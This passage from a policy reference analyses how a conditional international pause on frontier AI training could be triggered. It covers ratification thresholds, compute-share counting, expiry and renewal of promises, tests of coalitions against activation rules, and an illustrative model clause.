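Excluding company pledges from the count works well with using company disclosures as evidence, and a state guarantee can be a narrow exception under the ceiling. A separate company threshold does more harm than good while the labs' compute is so uncertain and the legal obstacles to agreements between them are so great.

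Companies would contribute most by supporting laws that let their governments stop them. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November would allow the American government to block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to build the next one. Lifland supports giving the government this power, and estimates that a waiting period of that length, adopted in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which is far less than a pause. But a ratification should count only once the domestic law is ready, and a government that could already block a training run would have much less left to pass. AI Futures Project had planned for an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but in *How to pace the US frontier* it also concludes that starting at home may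 be better.

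## Expiry dates, changing thresholds and updated weights

A state that ratifies a conditional pause in 2027 might wait until 2030 for enough others to follow. By then it may have a new government and a much larger AI industry, and more countries may be able to train frontier models. The drafters have to decide whether a state's promise expires if too few others join, whether the participation threshold changes while states wait, and how often to recalculate national shares.

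### What a state owes while it waits

Article 18 of the Vienna Convention (reproduced by italaw) obliges states that have signed or ratified a treaty not to defeat its purpose before it enters into force. A state that has only signed is free of this duty once it makes clear that it does not intend to join, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court. A state that has ratified is bound while it waits, but only if entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The Convention doesn't define undue delay, so a government that ratified a pause and then waited six years for it to take effect could argue that it was no longer bound.

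It is also unclear which acts would defeat a pause that hasn't begun. Training a large model probably wouldn't, because the treaty allows it until activation, but selling a million chips to a non-party might. The treaty should therefore list the interim duties, such as reporting chip transfers and giving notice before withdrawing a ratification, and specify when they end.

### Why an open-ended promise grows stale

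Suppose a treaty caps training at the size of today's largest run. If frontier runs keep growing fourfold a year, the cap will be a sixteenth of the largest run after two years and a sixty-fourth after three. A state that had little to give up when it ratified would have to give up far more when the pause began.

In the earlier invented example, the state's cost was 20 and its safe share 60%. If the cost rose to 50 and nothing else changed, the safe share would be 75%. A pause that started at 70% coverage would have left the state 20 better off at the cost it faced when it signed, but would leave it 10 worse off after the rise.

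The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It does not solve this problem. It has unlimited duration and no lapse date, and its review conferences begin only after entry into force. If the treaty never took effect, governments would have no scheduled occasion to reconsider their ratifications.

### Two agreements with deadlines

In December 1996, the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) committed a group of governments to abolish tariffs on computers, chips and telecommunications equipment, but only if participants with approximately 90% of world trade in these products had accepted by 1 April 1997. The first group accounted for "well over 80 per cent" of that trade. It included Taiwan, under its customs-territory name, five years before Taiwan joined the WTO.

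The European Community had insisted on the 90% threshold, according to the trade newsletter SUNS (1997). WTO members must normally extend a tariff cut to all other members, so a low threshold would have let many countries benefit without cutting their own tariffs.

The deadline seems to have focused participants' efforts. They had to file detailed commitments by 1 March, and CORDIS's *WTO Information Technology Agreement nears conclusion* (1997) reported filings covering more than 90% of trade at about that date. The final figure, in the WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration* (1997), was above 92%. Membership later grew from 29 to 82, covering about 97% of trade, according to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* page. Countries that wanted to attract electronics firms had their own reasons to join, whereas an AI pause offers outsiders much less reason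 to do so.

The declaration also let participants go ahead if participation fell "somewhat short" of 90%, taking into account whether their own main trading partners had joined. That flexibility is harmless for tariffs, which a government can restore. In a pause, it would let governments decide again whether to go ahead, although the condition was supposed to settle their commitment.

The other agreement, from 1994, revised the rules for deep-seabed mining in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. States applied it provisionally from 16 November 1994, before it was in force. Under the article reproduced by i-law, provisional application would end on 16 November 1998 unless at least seven states from a specified list, including five developed countries, had consented to be bound. According to the United Nations, the agreement entered into force on 28 July 1996, more than two years before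 that deadline.

This deadline ended only the early duties. Ratifications would have remained valid, and the agreement could still have taken effect later. A pause could use the same rule for chip registration. If the United States and China hadn't both ratified within, say, three years, the other members could stop admitting inspectors without withdrawing from the treaty.

Two successes are weak evidence that deadlines work, because negotiators may set them mainly when they expect to meet them. A government that opposes a pause but doesn't want the blame for blocking it can also keep studying the treaty until the deadline passes.

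### How long a promise should last

Finke assesses time limits on restrictions that are already in force. Finke gives a fixed limit followed by an extension vote high ratings for verifiability and precedent, a medium rating for preserving sovereignty, and a low rating for accuracy, since a date doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Developers who expect the limits to end could prepare to expand, and lobbyists could try to influence the extension vote. Finke nevertheless recommends that an agreement last five years, with a possible two-year extension if members can't agree on conditions for relaxing it.

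The first objection mostly doesn't apply before activation, because developers are still training and have nothing to resume. The objection about lobbying still applies, because a chipmaker that could not defeat ratification in 2027 would get another chance at the renewal date.

A short limit also reduces the chance of activation. Suppose the United States and China each have an independent 30% chance of ratifying each year until they do. The chance that both ratify is 26% within two years and 69% within five. A two-year promise with an easy renewal is a reasonable compromise. A legislature could approve renewals in advance, so that the government could renew just by sending a letter to the depositary.

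All promises should expire on the same date. If each lasted two years from the deposit of the state's ratification, a state that ratified in January 2027 would have dropped out before another ratified in February 2029. Each state should also decide for itself whether to renew. A majority vote could hold a state to its promise for longer than it agreed, and a unanimity rule would let one state end everyone's promises. With separate renewals, the certifier only has to count the states that remain.

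### A threshold that fell twice

Fishing-vessel safety rules show what lowering a threshold can achieve. i-law's *Torremolinos International Convention for the Safety of Fishing Vessels, 1977* and i-law's *Torremolinos Protocol of 1993* contain the first two conditions, and IMO (2026) describes the third. All three conditions count vessels at least 24 meters long. The percentages are based on IMO's current figure of 45,000 such vessels.

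| Agreement | States | Vessels required | Share of today's fleet | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 convention | 15 | Half the world's fleet | 50% | Never in force |
| 1993 protocol | 15 | 14,000 | 31% | Never in force |
| 2012 agreement | 22 | 3,600, on the high seas | 8% | Threshold reached in February 2026 |

The lower threshold was probably not the only reason the third attempt succeeded. IMO's *The Torremolinos International Convention for the Safety of Fishing Vessels* attributes the first failure largely to technical problems, and the later texts also changed the safety rules. Even so, the 2012 agreement took almost 14 years to reach its threshold of 3,600 vessels.

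China, which has the world's largest fishing fleet, is not among the 28 members. Other countries can accept that, because a safer trawler protects its own crew whether or not Chinese trawlers are safer. If an AI pause lowered its threshold enough to start without China, its members would still be exposed to AI development there.

### Fixed, rising and falling thresholds

The next table shows how four rules affect the invented state, whose net result at coverage s is 200s − 120. Each rule sets the threshold at 80% in the first year. The pause begins in the fourth year, with coverage exactly at that year's threshold.

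| Rule | Threshold in year 4 | Result if the cost is still 20 | Result if the cost has risen to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 80% | +40 | +10 |
| Rising by 5 points a year | 95% | +70 | +40 |
| Falling by 10 points a year | 50% | −20 | −50 |
| Falling, but never below 65% | 65% | +10 | −20 |

A falling threshold works against early signers because the share they need tends to rise after they sign. Even a minimum threshold that looked safe at signing can become too low. If drafters include a falling threshold, each state should be able to withdraw before a reduction takes effect.

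A falling threshold also rewards waiting. If the example state stayed out until the others could start at 60%, it would gain 60 without giving anything up. If it joined a pause that started at 80%, it would gain only 40. Every state that expects the threshold to fall far enough for the pause to start without it has the same reason to wait.

A rising threshold protects signers better and gives supporters a reason to hurry, but opponents can delay until it is too high to meet. The ceiling proposed earlier on any single outsider's compute already has a similar effect, because each new state above the ceiling must join or admit inspectors. *Compute Forecast*, from the scenario project Europe 2031, lists announced projects of at least a gigawatt in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada, Brazil, France and Portugal. By Stanford HAI's figures, a gigawatt supports more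 than half a million H100-equivalents, over four times the proposed ceiling of 130,000. If each of these eight countries had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be 17%.

The ceiling would change in the meantime, because its formula depends on the size of the frontier run. If that run grows fourfold a year while outsiders' compute grows 3.3-fold, the ceiling rises slightly faster than their stocks. Once the pause begins, the members' frontier stops growing, but outsiders' compute may keep growing. At 3.3-fold annual growth, an outsider with 100,000 H100-equivalents on activation day would pass 130,000 in less than three months unless the members cut off its chip supply. A moving ceiling is therefore useful before activation, but afterwards the members have to rely on export controls to limit outsiders' compute.

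Drafters should be careful with thresholds written as absolute amounts, because they give less protection as the world's stock of computing power grows. A requirement that members hold 15 million H100-equivalents would have covered 88% of the world stock that Stanford HAI counted at the end of 2025. If the stock grew 3.3-fold a year, the same requirement would cover 27% after one year and 8% after two.

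### Starting some duties earlier

Staging offers another way to make activation easier. Lighter duties begin at low participation and the training limits begin later. But a weaker version of the training limit isn't automatically safe at a lower share. Suppose a half-strength limit halves the gain, the cost and the expected loss from being overtaken. The condition for safety becomes

½·B(s) ≥ ½·c + ½·L·q(1 − s)

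The halves cancel, so the safe share remains 60%. A stage can start earlier only if it reduces the loss and the risk of being overtaken by more than it reduces the gain. Registering chips and admitting inspectors to factories would probably qualify, because neither slows a developer much, but a temporary halt to the largest training runs would not.

A first stage could begin with twenty or thirty states, and export controls on outsiders could follow once the main chip suppliers had joined. The training limits would still not apply until the United States and China had joined and the rest of the full condition was met. States can also act early without a legal trigger. When the fishing-vessel agreement had the required 22 states but only 2,636 of the required 3,600 vessels, the IMO published guidance for governments that wanted to apply it voluntarily. Voluntary application works for duties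 a state is willing to perform alone, but stopping frontier training is not one of them.

### How quickly a share changes

Stanford HAI estimates that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but its totals for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 imply only 2.5-fold growth in 2025. Some of the earlier growth may reflect wider coverage, because figures for chipmakers other than Nvidia and Google start only in 2024.

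If a state's compute grows g-fold a year while the world total grows 3.3-fold, its share after t years is

s(t) = s(0) · (g / 3.3)^t

The starting shares and growth rates below are invented.

| State's annual growth | Share now | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 1% | 2.4% | 5.9% |
| 5-fold | 2% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 3.3-fold | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2-fold | 10% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

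A state that doubles its compute every year therefore loses nearly two thirds of its share in two years. The first state, which started with a tenth as much compute, overtakes it in less than two years.

The effect is larger when the condition measures only countries other than the United States and China. Suppose one of these countries holds 10% of the group's compute and grows its compute eightfold a year while the others grow theirs 3.3-fold. Its share reaches 21% after a year and 40% after two. If it stays out and countries listed with 65% in a frozen table join, their real share is 57% after a year and 44% after two, but the table still puts them at 65%, above a 60% threshold. The ceiling on outsiders would catch that country, provided the certifier applied it to current figures.

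Without an update, the fast-growing country's share would be wrong by about 11 points after a year, but only about two points after three months. Estimates for this group of countries may already be off by 14 points, so updating more often than quarterly would add little.

### Forecasts of regional shares

Europe 2031 forecasts slower growth because it assumes that shortages in the chip supply chain, mainly of ASML's most advanced lithography machines, will reduce annual growth from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031. Global capacity would rise from roughly 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. The capacity in a table frozen at the start of 2026 would then be about 8% of the 2031 total. With constant 3.3-fold annual growth, it would be less than 1% of the total after five years.

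| Region | Share of AI capacity now | Forecast for 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Not given | A little under 70% |
| China | About 11% | About 15% |
| Europe | About 5% | Slightly above 5%, after 8% in 2028 |
| All others | Not given | About 11% |

The forecast assumes that companies build most of the European projects they have announced. China's rise to 15% comes from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project. The shares are in gigawatts. In H100-equivalents, Europe 2031 puts China's current share at about 5%, so whether China had a veto could depend on the unit a treaty used.

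In a second scenario, European governments push for 15% of world capacity by 2031. Europe would then hold nearly three fifths of the compute outside the United States and China, compared with about a third in the main forecast. Acting together, European states could meet a requirement for half of that compute without other countries, or prevent it from being met. Negotiators signing a treaty in 2027 can't know which of these futures to provide for, which is a strong reason to use current figures.

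### Who gains from each way of updating

Fixed dates give everyone notice and the certifier time to work, but they favor countries that can speed up deliveries just before a count. Some refrigerant producers apparently did something similar by adding new plants before their baseline years. Quarterly dates limit the gain, because an extra shipment raises a country's share only until other countries' deliveries catch up.

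**Automatic formulas** favor fast-growing states, which gain weight without having to ask for it. A formula can also determine when the weights are updated. If the treaty required a new table of weights whenever the world stock had grown by half, updates would come about every four months at 3.3-fold annual growth, every six months at 2.2-fold, and every 22 months at 1.25-fold. States would instead bargain over the formula during drafting, when China would have reason to prefer gigawatts as the unit and the United States H100-equivalents.

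Requiring a vote to change the weights favors states that benefit from the existing ones. The 1996 tariff agreement provided for periodic reviews of the product list, with additions by consensus, but the major expansion came only in 2015, when more than 50 members added 201 products. A fixed table of points can also give one state a veto. According to OECD Pillars' *OECD Releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention*, an OECD convention on taxing large multinationals needs 600 of 1,000 points to take effect, and the United States holds 486. All other countries together hold 514, so the United States keeps its veto as long as the table is unchanged. The OECD adds that once at least 30 states and 60% of the multinationals' parent companies are covered, the states that have ratified decide when the convention starts. In a pause, that extra decision would give reluctant members another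 chance to delay.

Where the drafters put the weights matters as much as the voting rule. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It lets a majority of its Executive Council change technical limits, and in an emergency the Director-General can change some of them immediately for thirty days. Amendments to the main articles need every member's acceptance. If the weights were among the technical limits, a few states on the council could change the trigger, but if they were in the main articles, one state could keep an outdated table in place. The council also couldn't update anything while the treaty waited for ratifications, because the treaty creates the council.

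The treaty should therefore contain the threshold and the formula, and the technical panel should recalculate the shares each quarter without a vote on the results. Finke suggests letting a new organization work out the conditions for relaxing an agreement after it starts. The activation condition has to be set before anyone signs, because otherwise an early signer would be promising to stop without knowing how many others had to stop with it.

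## Testing complete conditions against the same coalitions

A drafter who has settled the threshold, the certifier and the updates can still write a clause that starts the wrong pause. Running several complete conditions against the same groups of states shows where each one goes wrong. The test uses five conditions:

- Sixty states have joined.
- The United States and China have joined.
- Participants hold 80% of world compute.
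- The United States, China and the main chipmaking states (Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands) have joined, and participants hold 90% of compute.
- Participants reach a score of 60, with compute weighted at 0.5, chip production at 0.3 and population at 0.2.

### The figures

The shares are for late 2026, when the world probably has about 50 million H100-equivalents. The figure would be closer to 40 million if many of the chips already sold have not yet been installed.

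| Group | Compute | Range | Chip production | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 70–78% | 5% | 4% |
| China | 10% | 5–15% | 5% | 17% |
| Europe | 4% | 3–5% | 0% | 7% |
| Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 6% | 3–9% | 90% | 3% |
| Gulf states | 3% | 1–5% | 0% | 1% |
| All others | 5% | 2–8% | 0% | 68% |

The American and Chinese figures are Epoch AI's import estimates, and the ranges reflect its other ways of counting. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) puts the EU's share below 5%, while Europe 2031 projects about 2 gigawatts by the end of the year, roughly 3% of the world total at the growth rate it assumes. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seem to have less computing power than one cluster Amazon runs for Anthropic.

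Nobody publishes comparable figures for the last three groups, so the split of the remaining 14 points among them is an assumption. The test also assumes that the United Arab Emirates holds two of the Gulf's three points, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, and that only the two superpowers hold more.

The chip production figures are the invented ones used earlier, with 85 points in Taiwan. Taiwan's real share is probably between 80% and 95%. TSMC supplies advanced wafers and packaging, two of the three scarce AI chip components that Epoch AI tracks. China's share is about 3% measured in compute and 13% measured in chips.

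### The results

| Coalition | States | Compute inside | Outside (million H100-equivalents) | Largest outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The US and China alone | 2 | 82% | 9 | UAE, 1 million |
| 2. The US and allies, without China | About 40 | 82% | 9 | China, 5 million |
| 3. China and 80 states, without the US | 81 | 14% | 43 | US, 36 million |
| 4. 100 states with little compute | 100 | 1% | 49.5 | US, 36 million |
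| 5. The US, China and Europe, without the Gulf | About 40 | 92% | 4 | UAE, 1 million |
| 6. Everyone except the UAE | About 190 | 98% | 1 | UAE, 1 million |

The fifth coalition includes the other American allies, because the United States would probably bring them in. Taiwan joins as a customs territory in every coalition that includes the allies. The 80 states in the third coalition have 4% of compute and half the world's population, and the 100 states in the fourth have 40% of the population.

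The next table shows which conditions would start the pause. An asterisk marks a result that could change within measurement error.

| Coalition | 60 states | US and China | 80% of compute | US, China, 90% and chipmakers | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The US and China alone | No | Starts | Starts* | No | No (48.2) |
| 2. The US and allies, without China | No | No | Starts* | No | Starts (72.3) |
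| 3. China and 80 states, without the US | Starts | No | No | No | No (21.9) |
| 4. 100 states with little compute | Starts | No | No | No | No (8.5) |
| 5. The US, China and Europe, without the Gulf | No | Starts | Starts | Starts* | Starts (82.2) |
| 6. Everyone except the UAE | Starts | Starts | Starts | Starts | Starts (99.0) |

Whether a result is wrong depends on what makes a pause safe. A lenient standard requires only that the United States and China have both stopped, because Scher and colleagues think the next country would need a couple of years to catch up. A strict standard also requires that no outsider hold enough uninspected compute (roughly 130,000 H100-equivalents) to repeat the members' largest training run within about seven months. Coalitions 2, 3 and 4 fail both standards. The other three pass only the lenient one, because the Emirates could repeat that run in about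 a month.

### Pauses that start when they should not

The 60-state condition would start a pause in coalitions 3 and 4, even though more than 85% of the world's compute would be outside each coalition. Most members of coalition 4 would lose little, since they train no large models. But if Japan then ratified as the 101st member, it would have to pause at once, whatever the United States and China were doing. States with large AI industries would foresee this and not join.

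For conditions that relax a pause, Finke ranks accuracy above verifiability when governments take the danger as seriously as they took nuclear war. By that ranking, a head count does badly even though it is easy to verify.

The 80% condition does not distinguish between coalitions 1 and 2 because each leaves 9 million H100-equivalents outside. Dozens of countries hold the chips outside coalition 1, while China holds more than half of those outside coalition 2. An advocate of coalition 2 could reply that its members control the chip supply, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But a supply cut would take time to have an effect, and China could immediately train with the 5 million H100-equivalents it has already installed.

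Measurement error makes this worse. At 82%, the standard error is nearly five points, so there is about a one in three chance that a reported 82% is really below 80%. The certifier would have to decide whether to trigger a pause based on a difference smaller than the measurement error. On these figures, a threshold above 90% would require China to join, but the range for China is ten points wide.

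The weighted score would activate a pause without China but not one between the United States and China. This is mostly because Taiwan's factories are worth 25.5 points. If the certifier decided that Taiwan's accession didn't count, coalition 2 would fall from 72.3 to about 47 and the pause wouldn't start. A diplomatic dispute could therefore change the score much more than an error in counting chips.

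Changing the threshold would not fix the score. A coalition of every country except China would score 90.1, while coalition 5, which includes China, scores only 82.2. Any threshold high enough to require China would therefore block coalition 5.

On the strict standard, the sixth coalition is the most worrying, because all five conditions would start a pause that leaves the Emirates with a million H100-equivalents. Two of them set a threshold for total compute, one adds a score, and none limits how much compute a single outsider may hold. Members could cut off further chip deliveries, but the pause would begin with a rival that already has enough compute to train a frontier model.

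### Pauses that fail to start when they should

On the lenient standard, the 60-state condition also blocks two pauses it should allow. Coalitions 1 and 5 include both superpowers, and coalition 5 covers 92% of the world's compute, but neither has 60 members. A drafter could fix this only by lowering the required number of states, which would make it even easier for states with few chips to start a pause.

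Coalition 1 fails the fourth condition because the two superpowers hold only 82% of compute and the chipmakers are missing. Coalition 5 passes with 92%, two points above the threshold. The standard error at 92% is about 2.3 points, so roughly one time in five a certifier would report less than 90% and delay the pause because of measurement error alone.

Requiring the chipmaking states to join can block a pause for even less reason. If only the Netherlands stayed out, the pause would not begin, even though it would cover almost all of the world's compute and a supplier's refusal endangers members only slowly. South Korea is a harder case because Epoch AI lists a planned three-gigawatt data center there that might cost up to $35 billion.

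The drafters would also have to say which states count as chipmakers. Liu and Turobov divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and many countries could claim to be essential to at least one.

### Which error is worse

An early signer has more to fear from a false start. Take the invented state whose cost is 20 and whose loss if a rival overtakes it is 200. At 82% coverage it gains 82, so it breaks even when the extra chance of being overtaken is 31%:

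82 − 20 − 0.31 × 200 = 0

In the earlier example, that chance was half the share left outside, which would be 9% here. That might be reasonable for coalition 1. In coalition 2, China would be about six months behind and free to continue, so Washington would probably put the chance well above 31%. If the pause fails to start, an early signer loses only the benefit it hoped for and the small effort of ratifying.

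A false start is also slow to undo. Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving a pause, which is shorter than the notice required by about 70% of the 86 agreements one study examined. If the condition wrongly blocks coalition 1, the United States and China can sign a bilateral agreement instead, if both still want one.

People who want a pause have reason to fear a missed start more. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes it more likely that chips will spread, supply bottlenecks will loosen and AI systems will speed up their own development, any of which could make verification harder. Waiting months for a better coalition might therefore remove the chance of a verifiable pause altogether.

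But this argument supports risking a false start only when both superpowers are in the coalition. In coalition 2, dangerous development would continue in China, so an advocate who wants the race to end should reject that pause for much the same reason as an early signer. The two could reasonably disagree about coalitions 1, 5 and 6, where the early signer worries about being overtaken by the Emirates and the advocate worries more about having no pause.

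### A model clause

The following clause was written for this reference. It doesn't come from any treaty or published draft, and an international lawyer would need to rework it.

> 1. The training limits in this Treaty begin seven days after the Panel certifies that paragraphs 2, 3 and 4 are satisfied.
> 2. The United States of America and the People's Republic of China have ratified without reservations and have laws ready to enforce the limits.
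> 3. Other participants hold at least 60% of the compute outside those two states.
> 4. No non-participant has enough compute outside the Panel's inspections to repeat the participants' largest training run within seven months.
> 5. "Compute" means installed AI chips, measured in H100-equivalents at 16-bit precision.
> 6. A chip counts for participants only if its host state and its owner's home state have both joined. Otherwise it counts for each of those states that has not joined.
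> 7. The Panel counts chips as they stood on the last day of the latest calendar quarter.
> 8. Seven of the Panel's nine experts must agree. They take evidence from the states in paragraph 2 for 30 days and report within 45 days.
> 9. Before the limits begin, a state may withdraw its ratification on four months' notice.
> 10. Ratifications lapse two years after the Treaty opens for signature, and every two years after that, unless states renew them by letter.

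This clause would not start the pause with any of the six coalitions as they stand. The first four fail because a superpower is missing or nobody else has joined. In coalition 5, the other participants hold 10 of the 18 points outside the United States and China, or 56%, and the Emirates are over the ceiling. In coalition 6, the Emirates are the only obstacle, and the pause could start if they opened nearly all of their compute to inspectors. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a suitable model for later checks, since it requires a member to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect.

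The clause counts installed compute because an outsider could train with it immediately. It specifies a numerical precision because the same chips can have very different totals depending on the precision. Epoch AI's entry for a planned phase of Colossus 2 lists 2.8 × 10^21 operations per second at 8-bit precision, half as many at 16-bit and a quarter as many at 32-bit, which is the precision Miotti's model treaty uses to define a FLOP. At any precision, the count would not reflect the danger from an outsider with few chips and a stolen frontier model.

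The ceiling in paragraph 4 creates a veto that could extend to Taiwan, unless Taiwan accepted inspections, as it has for its nuclear reactors, and Beijing tolerated them. The clause avoids naming Taiwan. Someone who accepts the lenient standard would delete paragraph 4 and start the pause sooner.

The clause uses the latest quarter's figures as its baseline because a fixed table would become outdated while states were ratifying. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter's total. One supplier added about 4% of the world's stock in three months, more than the whole Gulf's share in the test. With current figures, however, a government can't calculate before it ratifies whether its signature will start the pause, as it could with a published table, and the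 loser of a close count will blame the Panel.

A panel of experts does the certifying because the depositary can count ratifications but not chips. Washington and Beijing might still refuse to let nine experts decide when their companies must stop. Paragraph 4 also depends on finding hidden military clusters in third countries, and the 30 days for evidence help only if the two governments are willing to reveal what their intelligence services know.

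The margin is the ten points between the 60% in paragraph 3 and the half that members need. If declarations cut the error for participants to 5%, while the error for outsiders stays at 30%, the standard error at a reported 60% is about seven points, so the true share has about a 91% chance of exceeding half. However, the margin also rejects coalition 5's share of 56%, which may well be sufficient. A drafter who keeps the ceiling could reasonably drop the margin.

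Ratifications lapse after two years so that no government is bound in 2032 by a judgment it made about the AI of 2027. But opponents of the pause would get a new chance to defeat it at every renewal, and they would need to succeed only once, in either Washington or Beijing. Even if legislatures had approved renewals in advance, a new president could decline to send the renewal letter.
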